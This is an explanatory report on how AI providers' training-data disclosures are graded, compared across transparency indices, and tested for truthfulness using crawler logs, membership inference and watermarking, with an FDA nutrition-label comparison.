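When few sections apply to a model, those that do can dominate the grade. Data processing is worth up to 84 usefulness points, more than the 74 available to Apertus for the document, general information and public datasets sections combined. Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, has an A+ for transparency but only a C+ for usefulness. In the AI Accountability Lab's overview, it scores between 88 and 100 for usefulness in every applicable section except data processing, where it scores 39.

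### Optional information

Blankvoort and colleagues write that they counted the template's optional fields as mandatory, to reward providers that do more than required. That would be a questionable way to measure compliance, since the European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline". A provider could complete every required field and still get a poor grade.

In practice the evaluators seem to have been more lenient. The scores for Phi-4 and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 add up only if the evaluators excluded optional comment fields that the companies had left blank. In the section on scraped data, for example, the optional field covers metrics on extra domains and the addresses of individual works, and is worth 100 points. GPT-5.5 scored 73% for transparency in that section, but would have scored about 60% if the blank field had counted.

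Providers lose points for leaving recommended details out of required fields. The AI Accountability Lab explains that GPT-5.5 lost points mainly because OpenAI gave high-level information where the template encourages more detail. For instance, it appears to have lost 39 points because OpenAI's description of the websites it scraped left out details that the lab calls "suggested".

The lab also states that low-quality summaries are likely to breach Article 53(1)(d). This inference is reasonable for Phi-4's blank sections, if one ignores the later deadline. It is weaker for a summary graded C, which may have lost many points on details that the Commission only encourages. A regulator would need to separate those deductions from deductions for missing required details, but the letter grade combines them.

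### Weights and evaluators

The researchers describe finding the summaries as their largest challenge, yet a provider that hides its summary loses very few points. The metric for whether the document is easy to find has a weight of 1, and the one for whether it appears alongside the model has a weight of 3. OpenAI linked to its GPT-5.5 summary only from a help page and lost 3.5 of the 323 applicable usefulness points for doing so. It also seems to have kept all three points for timeliness, even though the summary was apparently at least six weeks late. These weights are hard to defend, because a summary that nobody can find is useless however well the provider filled it in.

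The researchers present the weights as their own judgment and expect providers to dispute some of them. They haven't yet tested them with copyright holders, privacy groups or the AI Office. Such a test could change the results, because the weights can decide a grade, as the Bielik case shows.

For the first five summaries, one researcher scored every metric. A second researcher then reviewed the scores with the first, and they recorded no disagreements. This catches slips, but it doesn't show whether two people working separately would reach the same scores. The usual test is to have both score the same document independently and measure how often they agree. That would be especially useful for metrics that depend on opinion, such as whether a non-expert could understand a description. The researchers also compared the results with their own impressions of the summaries and judged the scores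 fair, but they had done the scoring themselves.

The template makes consistent scoring harder. Many of its fields take free text, and Blankvoort and colleagues found that providers filled them in very differently. The researchers also struggled to define an ideal answer, because the Commission had finalized the template in private and they didn't know why it had included some fields and left out others. They recommend more structured questions and a guide to the answers the Commission expects.

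The researchers asked the four providers that had clearly published a summary to discuss the findings, and only the Swiss team behind Apertus responded. It confirmed the faults the researchers had identified and promised to take them into account in its next summary. This is some evidence that the researchers read the document correctly, though it comes from the provider with the best grades.

### Grades in December 2026

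By 2 December the lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries it had found. Of these, 46 had a C+ or a C for transparency. Usefulness was worse, with 27 summaries at D+ or below. The AI Accountability Lab's scores differ sharply between types of provider:

| Providers | Summaries | Transparency, mean (range) | Usefulness, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers of open models | 9 | 89 (81–97) | 88 (68–97) |
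| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | 29 | 61 (32–71) | 47 (24–55) |
| Mistral | 5 | 56 (54–58) | 58 (all 58) |
| Chinese companies | 7 | 55 (43–70) | 44 (39–53) |

The small developers are Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France, Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The Chinese companies are MiniMax, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. The other 14 summaries come from a mixed group that includes Bria AI, Aleph Alpha, NVIDIA, Amazon and Midjourney. Midjourney has the lowest grades in that group (D and D+).

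The means weight each summary equally, even though a company's summaries are often nearly identical. Six of Anthropic's eight summaries have the same two overall scores, 57 and 48. Twelve of the 16 summaries not yet graded are Microsoft's, many for older Phi models. If they resemble the summary for Phi-4, the mean for the large companies will fall.

Part of the small developers' lead comes from having less to declare. None of the nine summaries reports training on user data, and five report no scraping by the developer. The large companies have longer forms to complete for all their flagship language models. The section on public datasets allows a fairer comparison because nearly every provider has to fill it in, so gaps there reflect what the companies chose to disclose. The small developers all score 100 for usefulness in that section and between 85 and 100 for transparency. OpenAI's transparency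 scores are between 46 and 50, Anthropic's are between 36 and 41, and Google's are 6.

The gap is much narrower for scraping. The four small-developer summaries that report scraping score between 75 and 88 for transparency, compared with 73 for OpenAI and 80 for Microsoft's newer MAI models. The small developers do better on usefulness, scoring 51 to 100, compared with 24 for OpenAI and 39 for the MAI models.

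Microsoft's record suggests that a provider can improve quickly. Its six MAI summaries scored 69 to 71 for transparency and 46 to 50 for usefulness, roughly twice Phi-4's scores, though the usefulness scores are still below the pass mark.

### Recurring faults

Missing domain lists lowered scores the most. The AI Accountability Lab had found no such lists by August, and a summary without one loses 50 points for transparency and 50 for usefulness. GPT-5.5's summary scored 47.52% for usefulness, a D+. With a proper list and no other change, it would have scored about 63%, a C+. A list would also have raised Bielik's usefulness grade from C+ to B+.

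There may have been some progress since. The summaries for Pleias 1.0, Apertus v1.5, Adobe Firefly and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family now have full usefulness scores for scraped data. Each would have needed an accessible, readable list to get that score, unless the evaluators decided that the list metrics didn't apply.

A related fault is naming Common Crawl without saying which version was used. A website owner who knows the version can look for her pages in it. Otherwise she would have to search every version and still wouldn't know which one the provider used. In its list of large public datasets for GPT-5.5, OpenAI named only Common Crawl, without giving the version. The AI Accountability Lab gave that section 7.69% for usefulness, partly because of this list and partly because it found other descriptions too technical for ordinary readers.

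Some providers, including Mistral, don't name their crawlers. Website owners usually block a crawler by entering its name in a file called robots.txt, so they can't block a specific crawler this way without knowing its name. Providers are supposed to give the name in the template, so a regulator can easily establish the omission.

Vague answers are harder to penalise than blank ones. The AI Accountability Lab quotes Anthropic's statement that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, which leaves open when it collected the rest. On illegal content, OpenAI used "may" for GPT-5.5, as Microsoft had, and seems to have lost half the points on a 15-point metric for it. Half credit is generous, since "may" would still be accurate if the company had done nothing.

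Providers also rarely explain how they keep up with opt-out requests, or what they do when a court order or copyright complaint takes a public dataset offline. GPT-5.5 lost 36 usefulness points because OpenAI didn't describe how it handles datasets with opt-outs or how it keeps up with requests. The researchers found that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

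Even basic contact details vary. The lab marked OpenAI down for giving a generic contact point, the postal address of its Dublin office. In the summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) gives an email address specifically for requests about its language models, which an author can use to ask about her book.

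## Scoring whole companies on transparency

A grade for one legal document leaves out most of what a company could disclose about its AI. A public summary contains nothing about energy use, safety tests or how many people use a model. Some monitors therefore score companies on everything they publish, whether or not a law requires it. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have done this since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model.)

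### How a company earns a point

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about a company's flagship model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by stage. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money, and 20 of them concern training data. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company sets and enforces its rules.

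Each indicator has a definition, notes on what a company must disclose to satisfy it, and an example of a good answer. A sufficient answer earns one point and anything less earns nothing, so a company's total is the number of indicators it satisfies. Unlike the Dublin scheme, this one has no half marks or weights, so naming the firm that supplied the computing power earns as much as naming the five largest public datasets.

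The team made many indicators stricter in 2025. For example, a company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several of its model's capabilities, even a general one. Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Under another, more lenient rule, a company that doesn't have a piece of information can earn the point by admitting this and naming whoever has it. This probably explains how Writer, which sells AI to businesses, earned all five points for usage data even though no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. A point therefore doesn't always mean that the public has learned the information.

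### Gathering and scoring the evidence

In 2023 the team collected public information itself and let companies contest the scores. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports addressing every indicator. These reports could include facts the companies had never published, and the team then published the reports.

Fewer companies cooperated in 2025. The team contacted 23 companies and seven (30%) agreed to write reports, down from 74% the year before, according to the index's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company replied that it didn't consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy.

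Six important companies hadn't agreed to write reports, so the team wrote them itself. It used only official sources, such as company websites, model cards and filings with regulators, not press coverage. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) makes all 13 reports public, so readers can check the evidence behind a score.

For these six companies, the team also tried an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches of the company's own web pages and read any PDFs it found. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. It did best on downstream indicators, where the facts are scattered over many pages. The researchers did better on upstream ones, which usually require reading a few long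 documents closely.

The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed everything it found, and they alone decided the scores. This was a sensible precaution, especially because Claude 4 was one of the models being assessed. The test probably understates what a newer agent could do.

Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 answers and agreed on 89.4% of them. The Dublin grades have not yet had such a consistency test. The 89.4% figure overstates the scorers' consistency, because most answers failed at first and even careless scorers would often agree on a failure. If both had awarded points at random at the initial rate of about 31%, they would have agreed about 57% of the time. They disagreed only about a quarter as often as they would have by chance, which is still a good result.

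### The 2025 scores

| Company | Model | Score | Change since 2024 | Report written by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | Company |
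| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | V7 | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | New | Index team |

The companies' average score was 40.69. One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only scores of 46 and 31 are consistent with that average. Companies did worst on upstream indicators, earning about 27% of the points, compared with 46% on model indicators and 49% on downstream indicators. For disclosing how they acquired their training data, OpenAI earned one point out of 12, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI earned none.

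IBM earned all 34 upstream points. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the announcement of the results by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), IBM was the only company to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data and to describe the data well enough for other researchers to reproduce it. It also disclosed that the model cost about $10 million. Wan and colleagues disclose that the Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, and say these did not affect the scores.

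Other companies gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators is proprietary. Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful material where a future model will learn from it. Wan and colleagues also suspect that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But they conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mainly on how much each company values it.

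IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do the same, because they spend far more on each model and have more to lose if a rival copies their methods. IBM and the other two highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, which may want assurances about training data before they build on a model.

### Why the average fell

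The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Neither the rise nor the fall reliably measures how companies' behavior changed.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the year before, but it scored 14 developers instead of 10 and relied on reports from the companies. Those reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Much of the 21-point rise in the average score therefore came from asking companies directly. The information became public, so transparency did improve, but many companies might not have disclosed it without being asked.

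The list of companies changed again in 2025. The average score of the nine companies that appeared in both years fell by about 6 points, from about 55 to 49, while the average for the whole index fell by 17. The rest of the decline came from four newcomers, with an average of 21.5, replacing five developers that had averaged more than 60.

Even the 6-point drop isn't all due to the companies' conduct. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and 36 were revised, many to be stricter. Another difference is that Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025.

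The best evidence that some companies became more secretive comes from comparing their answers on the same subjects in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, and AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but neither gave this information in 2025. Meta stopped saying how many chips it had used and published no technical report for Llama 4. Mistral, by contrast, lost a point because its 2025 flagship, unlike its 2024 flagship, was not free to download.

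These cases support the headline that transparency is declining, at least at several large companies. But the 17-point fall exaggerates the trend. A score on only the nine unchanged indicators would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't give one. The six companies that the team has scored every year have improved over a longer period, averaging about 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2025, despite the stricter indicators. Meta and OpenAI led that group in 2023 but now have the two lowest scores in it.

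### What effort is worth

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. A company can use its report to disclose information that outsiders can't find, such as how it organises its staff. But companies that agree to write reports may also be more open to begin with.

Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that depend on something already public, such as terms of use or downloadable weights. Writing a report shouldn't raise these scores much. Companies that wrote one still averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the others. So they probably were more open, but the gap was proportionally much smaller than in the full index, which suggests that writing a report also raised scores.

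Companies gained more points after seeing their initial scores. Each had a week to respond, and many then exchanged emails and met with the team. On average they clarified or corrected 18.9 answers and gained 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average, while AI21 Labs gained 19. A few of these changes were made because the team standardised its own criteria.

A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive or that it didn't assign anyone to the task. But effort alone doesn't explain the ranking. Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports and averaged 36.5, while Anthropic scored 46 on a report that the team wrote and then discussed at length with Anthropic's staff.

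The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the index's website. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same paper, not a new edition. The team had fixed the list of models in May 2025, so the scores were already dated when they came out. By then, OpenAI had replaced o3 with GPT-5, and Google had released Gemini 3.

### The European Open Source AI Index

DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all let anyone download the weights of their flagship models (the numbers that a model learns in training), yet they scored 32, 31 and 26 for transparency. Writer, which keeps its weights private, scored 72. The European Open Source AI Index, hosted by Radboud University in the Netherlands, focuses on openness and rates individual models instead of companies. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched it in February 2025 to make their earlier table, *Opening Up ChatGPT*, easier to use.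 Dick Blankvoort, first author on the Dublin grading scheme, has also worked on the index.

*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) sets out 14 dimensions of openness, including training data, documentation, licensing and access. As *How Open Are Open Models?* explains, a model gets 1 point for each open dimension, 0.5 for each partly open one and 0 for each closed one. For example, a programming interface that requires users to register counts as partly open.

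The founders want to expose "open-washing", or calling a model open after releasing only part of it. The "open" label matters legally because the AI Act has open-source exemptions. Dingemanse (2025) examined Lumo, an AI assistant from the privacy company Proton. Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source and said that the assistant used open-source language models, but did not name them. The index's news page called Lumo the least open of the "open" assistants. In December 2025, the page said that Mistral 3, a family of downloadable models, set no new standard for openness. The database has changed since then, and one version is dated 9 April 2026.

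### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies mainly on their safety practices. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise.

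The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades and keeps individual grades confidential. Readers can inspect the evidence but can't work out how it led to a grade, whereas they can trace how a point was awarded in the Stanford index. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that it is hard to tell poor safety practice from poor disclosure.

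Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. (The report's text gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, but its scorecard and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) both list a C.) Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

Grades for information sharing, the area closest to transparency, ranged from B+ for Anthropic to D− for DeepSeek and Mistral. Some of the area's ten indicators are questionable measures of openness. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe. A company can state its policy position this way without disclosing anything about its models.

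Eight companies appear in both this index and the Stanford one, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three of the eight in each. DeepSeek's rank differs most between the two. It is fourth of the eight in the Stanford index, where it earned points for describing its model and hardware, but seventh in this safety index, partly because it has not published a safety framework.

### High scores and legal compliance

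IBM and Writer have the two highest scores in the Stanford index, yet both were on the Dublin register's missing list on 2 December 2026. Mistral scored 18 in the Stanford index and came last in the AI Safety Index, but the Dublin researchers have found and graded five of its summaries.

The legal duty and the Stanford indicators only partly overlap. To earn the point for web crawling, a company must name its crawler and explain how websites can opt out, but it doesn't have to list the top domains, as the EU template requires. For public datasets, it only has to name the five largest, even if more pass the template's 3% threshold. A company can also satisfy every indicator without filling in the template.

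Companies that had signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on average than the others. Without IBM, the difference shrinks to 4 points. Wan and colleagues doubt that the Code affected the scores, since the Commission published it midway through their work. But they expect the public summaries to raise scores in the next edition, so they matched their training-data indicators to the template's categories.

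The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a list of relevant provisions in the EU Code and in state laws such as California's SB 53, but only as background. The table compares the three indices with the Dublin grades.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who scores | Can companies reply? | What a high score says about legal compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Disclosure of 100 facts about a company and its flagship model | University researchers, two for each answer | Yes, before publication | Little. It covers some of the same facts as the EU summary, but doesn't test whether a summary exists |
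| European Open Source AI Index | How open a model is on 14 dimensions | A small team of academics and community members | Anyone can propose changes to the public data | It supports a claim to the open-source exemption, but these providers still owe a summary |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices, governance and information sharing | Seven outside experts | Through a survey before grading, and by sending corrections afterwards | Very little. Reviewers see the laws only as background |
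| Dublin grades | The quality of one public summary | Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab | The lab invited four providers to discuss its first grades, and one did | More than the others, but optional details also affect the grade |

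## Testing whether a disclosure is true

Suppose two providers publish identically worded summaries, but one provider also trained on pirated books and left that out. The Dublin researchers would at first give both summaries the same grade, because they judge correctness by reading the document.

A provider can name data it didn't use, or fail to name data it did. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a problem of precision and the second a problem of recall. Omissions matter more to rightsholders. They are also harder to detect, because a checker has to guess what is missing and nobody can test for every book, although an author can test for her own.

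### Levels of data transparency

What an outsider can check depends on what the provider hands over. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of the data (level 1) from access to it (level 2):

| Level | What the provider gives | What a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: Dataset information | A description of the data's sources, size, contents and processing | Very little from the model alone |
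| 1b: Supply chain information | How the provider got the data, including consent, licences and the pay of data workers | Almost nothing, unless workers, vendors or data owners come forward |
| 2a: Membership access | A yes-or-no answer on whether a given document is in the data | Whether the provider admits to having the document. Confirming the answer takes the data itself |
| 2b: Subset access | Samples or parts of the data | What those parts contain and, if the sample is large and random, how representative the whole is |
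| 2c: Full access | All the data for one or more stages of training | The contents, and whether a given document is among them |

Neither the EU template nor California's AB 2013 goes beyond level 1. According to Shen and colleagues, no current policy requires membership access, though it is the least an author needs to learn whether a model was trained on her book. A provider could answer her falsely, but a false "no" about a named book is much riskier than a vague description of "public web data", because a court that later inspects the data can expose the lie.

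A checker with full access can compare how well the model predicts the disclosed text with how well it predicts other text, which helps to confirm that the provider used the disclosed data. But this comparison can't rule out a second, hidden dataset, and the checker can't tell from the files alone whether people consented or what data workers earned.

Searching the data is also difficult. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US court allowed data owners to inspect OpenAI's training data. Shen and colleagues point out that an inspector who searches for exact phrases would miss paraphrases and translations. They suggest research on cryptographic proofs, in which a provider commits to a dataset before training and then proves that every training step used only that data. This would address omissions without making the data public, but it is still at the research stage.

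### Lawsuits, licences and earlier papers

The easiest test is to compare a summary with other information about the provider. The AI Accountability Lab did this in August 2026 and found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

A lawsuit's value as evidence depends on the stage of the case. An admission by the provider or a finding by the court can establish that the provider used the data, but an allegation can't. The evidence must also concern the right model. A lawsuit filed in 2023 is about models whose summaries aren't due until August 2027, and the provider may have changed its data since.

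A licensing deal shows that a provider had access to the material, but not that it trained a particular model on it. Because a summary needn't name the licensors, a known deal can cast doubt only on a provider's claim to have licensed nothing. Google, for example, announced an expanded partnership with Reddit in 2024. If Google answers "yes" for licensed text, readers can't tell whether it came from Reddit.

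Older research papers can be more specific. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* notes that Google DeepMind once listed the top 20 web domains in its data. A monitor can use such a list to form questions about a newer model, though the company may since have dropped some of those sites.

Monitors can also compare a provider's own documents. OpenAI's California statement lists information from users among its sources, and its EU summaries also report user data. This agreement is weak evidence because the same company wrote both. A contradiction between statements about the same model would be much stronger evidence, because at least one of them would have to be wrong.

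### Crawler logs

A web server normally records the time of each visit, the page requested, the visitor's network address and the name the visiting program sent. A website owner can search these logs for the crawler names and collection dates listed in a summary.

If the site's owner finds the named crawler in her logs, she should check that the address belongs to the provider, because any program can use a false name. A confirmed visit proves that the provider requested the page, but not that it trained on it, since it may have discarded the page or collected it for a search engine. Finding no visit proves even less, because the provider may have used an unnamed crawler or taken the page from Common Crawl, or the owner may have deleted her old logs.

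Logs are more useful for testing what a provider says about its crawler's behaviour. If a provider states that its crawler always obeys the blocks in robots.txt files, a site owner can disprove this with a dated copy of her robots.txt file and a log of the crawler's confirmed visits to blocked pages, whatever the provider did with the pages afterwards.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Most tests rely on language models' tendency to predict text they were trained on better than similar text they weren't. Researchers measure a test's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen one that wasn't in the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

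*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. It compared texts used in training with unused texts, matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best tests had an average AUC of only 0.68, and the 15 tests that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.58. If the scores of used and unused texts are normally distributed with equal spread, a test with an AUC of 0.68 that wrongly flags 5% of unused texts would detect about 16% of used ones.

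The tests did far better on collections of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a well-known set of school problems, the more effective tests averaged 0.88, compared with 0.62 on ordinary web pages. A researcher therefore has a better chance of detecting that a provider trained on a public maths test than a blogger has of detecting that it trained on her posts.

Shi and colleagues also repeated the experiment without matching the texts, and the AUC of individual tests rose or fell by up to 0.42. A test can therefore score highly by detecting differences in topic or date, without detecting any training.

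*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more basic objection. To accuse a provider fairly, one must know how often the test would flag a text that the provider had not used. Researchers can measure this on small models by retraining them without the text, but outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. Instead, they usually compare the suspect text with texts published after training ended, which may differ from it in many other ways.

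Even a perfectly matched comparison text can mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, but not on the novels, would still assign a higher probability to a passage about Harry Potter than to the same passage about Leo Osborne. The test would wrongly indicate that the provider had used the novels.

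Testing a whole collection of documents at once gives a stronger signal. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, found that such tests were almost perfect in their experiments, even when the model had trained on the documents only about once. But the researchers had advantages that a publisher lacks. Their documents described invented events that nobody else had written about, and they had matching unused documents or comparison models. The strongest tests require many comparison models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained their own, but none had more than 1 billion parameters.

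Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested commercial OpenAI models on books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher headed by one of the authors. They gave each model a paragraph from a book and three machine-written paraphrases, and asked it to pick the original. They then checked whether the model did better on books published before its training data ended than on later ones.

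For paywalled text, GPT-4o had an AUC of 0.82, with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.60 to 0.96) because the result came from only 24 books. Two of the supposedly unseen books also turned out to be contaminated. Rosenblat and colleagues treat the result as evidence of training but not proof, which seems right. They also found all the books in LibGen, a library of pirated works, so even if OpenAI trained on them, the test can't show how it got them.

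The smaller GPT-4o Mini scored only 0.56, although its training data ended at the same time. OpenAI may have trained it on different data, or the smaller model may have memorised less. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a provider did not train on the material tested.

Getting a model to reproduce a text is much better evidence. If a short prompt produces a long and distinctive passage, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues consider this a sound form of proof, but Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models pieced together fragments to complete, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. The passage therefore has to be long and unusual, and the tester should check that it isn't widely quoted elsewhere. Failure to reproduce a text proves little because models can memorise text without repeating it on request.

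### Planted markers

A publisher who plans ahead can avoid the problem of finding fair comparison texts. Zhang and colleagues describe how:

1. The publisher draws a random string from a list of N candidates and hides it in a web page's code, where human readers won't see it.
2. After the model's release, she measures how predictable the model finds each candidate and ranks them.
3. She concludes that the model was trained on her string if it ranks among the k most predictable.

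If the model was not trained on the string, nothing distinguishes it from the other candidates. The risk of a false accusation is then at most:

k / N

With 1,000 candidates and a cutoff of the top ten, the risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds only if the publisher drew the string at random and it didn't influence anything else in the training data. A monitor that collects results from many publishers also has to allow for false alarms that occur by chance. If 50 publishers each ran an independent test with a 1% risk, the chance of at least one would be about 40%.

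Getting a model to learn the marker is harder. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) planted invented sequences in books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They could detect the sequences with an AUC of 0.75, but only when the sequences were longer and repeated many times. A provider that removes duplicate text before training would probably delete most of the copies.

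A watermark spreads the marker through the whole text. The publisher has a language model reword her articles, slightly favoring words chosen by a secret key. A model trained on the reworded articles may pick up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that this signal is detectable when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked, but few publishers could supply close to that share.

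Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried far smaller shares, between about 0.005% and 0.08% of a training run of 10 billion tokens. They found no clear signal when the model trained on the marked text about once, and a clear one only in models trained from scratch that went through the text about 8 or 16 times. One of their two keys also gave raised scores in models that hadn't trained on any marked text, so a publisher should test her key on other models first. The method also needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which can be costly to collect from a commercial service.

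*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes a method that queries a model to detect whether it was trained on a marked dataset, with a proven limit on false accusations. Its experiments covered fine-tuning, where a marked dataset can make up much of the training data. Most web articles enter a model earlier, in pretraining, where they are a tiny fraction of the data.

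A clear positive result from a well-planned marker test is the best evidence an outsider is likely to get that a model was trained on her text. A negative result may mean only that the signal was too faint or that the provider filtered the marker out.

But proving that a provider trained on the marked page doesn't by itself prove its disclosure false. The page may have reached the provider through its own crawler, Common Crawl or a purchased dataset, and the result contradicts the provider's summary only if the provider has denied using all of these routes. If the summary declares only "publicly available web data", nearly any result is consistent with it. Vague wording therefore lowers a provider's grade by a few points but makes it very hard to prove a disclosure false.

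### An example: Common Crawl without a version

Suppose a provider names Common Crawl as a public dataset but doesn't give the version or list any domains. A newspaper publisher wants to know whether the model was trained on her articles.

| Claim | Can she check it? |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl copied her articles | Yes. She can search for her site in each version |
| The provider used Common Crawl | No, she has to take the provider's word for it |
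| The provider used a version that contains her articles | Only if all versions contain them or none do |
| Her articles were still in the data after filtering | No |
| The provider didn't also get them elsewhere | No. Her logs may reveal a visit by its crawler, but can't rule out other routes |

The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that AI developers don't train on Common Crawl directly but choose from various filtered versions. An article's presence in Common Crawl's archive therefore shows only that the provider could have used it.

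Her firmest finding would be that no version contains her pages, which would show that the provider didn't get them from her site through Common Crawl. The provider may still have trained on copies that other sites had posted.

Knowing the version would settle the third claim but not the fourth, which is about filtering. A list of domains would also help. Hugging Face has proposed listing the top domains for Common Crawl data, which the template doesn't require. Even with that list, she would learn only about her site. To learn about a particular article, she would need an answer to a membership query.

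### What happened with nutrition labels

Advocates of AI transparency often compare disclosures about training data to nutrition labels on food. A 1990 law made those labels subject to uniform rules in the United States, and for a few years the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food to see whether the labels were true.

According to GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the FDA analysed 300 randomly selected products in 1994 and found 87% of the nutrient values within the allowed range. The range is fairly generous, since a naturally occurring vitamin, for instance, only has to reach 80% of the declared amount. Accuracy was higher for the values most shoppers look for, with Deseret News (1994) reporting 94% for fat and 93% for calories.

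Some nutrients did worse than the average. The share of samples outside the range was 48% for vitamin A, 48% for vitamin C and 32% for iron. (Shen and colleagues combine the two vitamin figures, reporting that 48% of products misrepresented "vitamin A and C volumes".) When the FDA repeated the exercise in 1996, the failure rate had dropped to 12% for vitamin C but was still 47% for vitamin A.

By 2008 the FDA had done no random sampling since the 1990s and had no plans to resume, citing limited resources and other priorities. It still tested some products, often because an inspector had noticed something odd, such as a candy bar labeled as having no fat or sugar. Of the 1,651 samples it tested from 2000 to 2006, 24% were in violation. Because inspectors often picked suspicious products, that figure doesn't show whether labels in general had become more or less accurate.

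Other checks couldn't fill the gap. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) had already warned that looking at a label doesn't verify its nutrient values. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, later complained in *FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling* that the FDA had implied its inspectors checked more than 28,000 labels for accuracy when, according to the group, they had only checked that a nutrition panel was there.

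These results are a reason not to assume that unverified disclosures are mostly false. They also show that errors can be concentrated in a few items, which only measurement can identify. Grading a training-data summary is much closer to reading a food label than to testing the food. Training-data summaries are also harder to test than food labels, because any laboratory can buy a candy bar and measure its fat, but nobody can yet measure a model's training data from the model. The closest equivalent to the FDA's random tests would be for a regulator to pick summaries at random and demand the records behind them.

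### Fact and doubt

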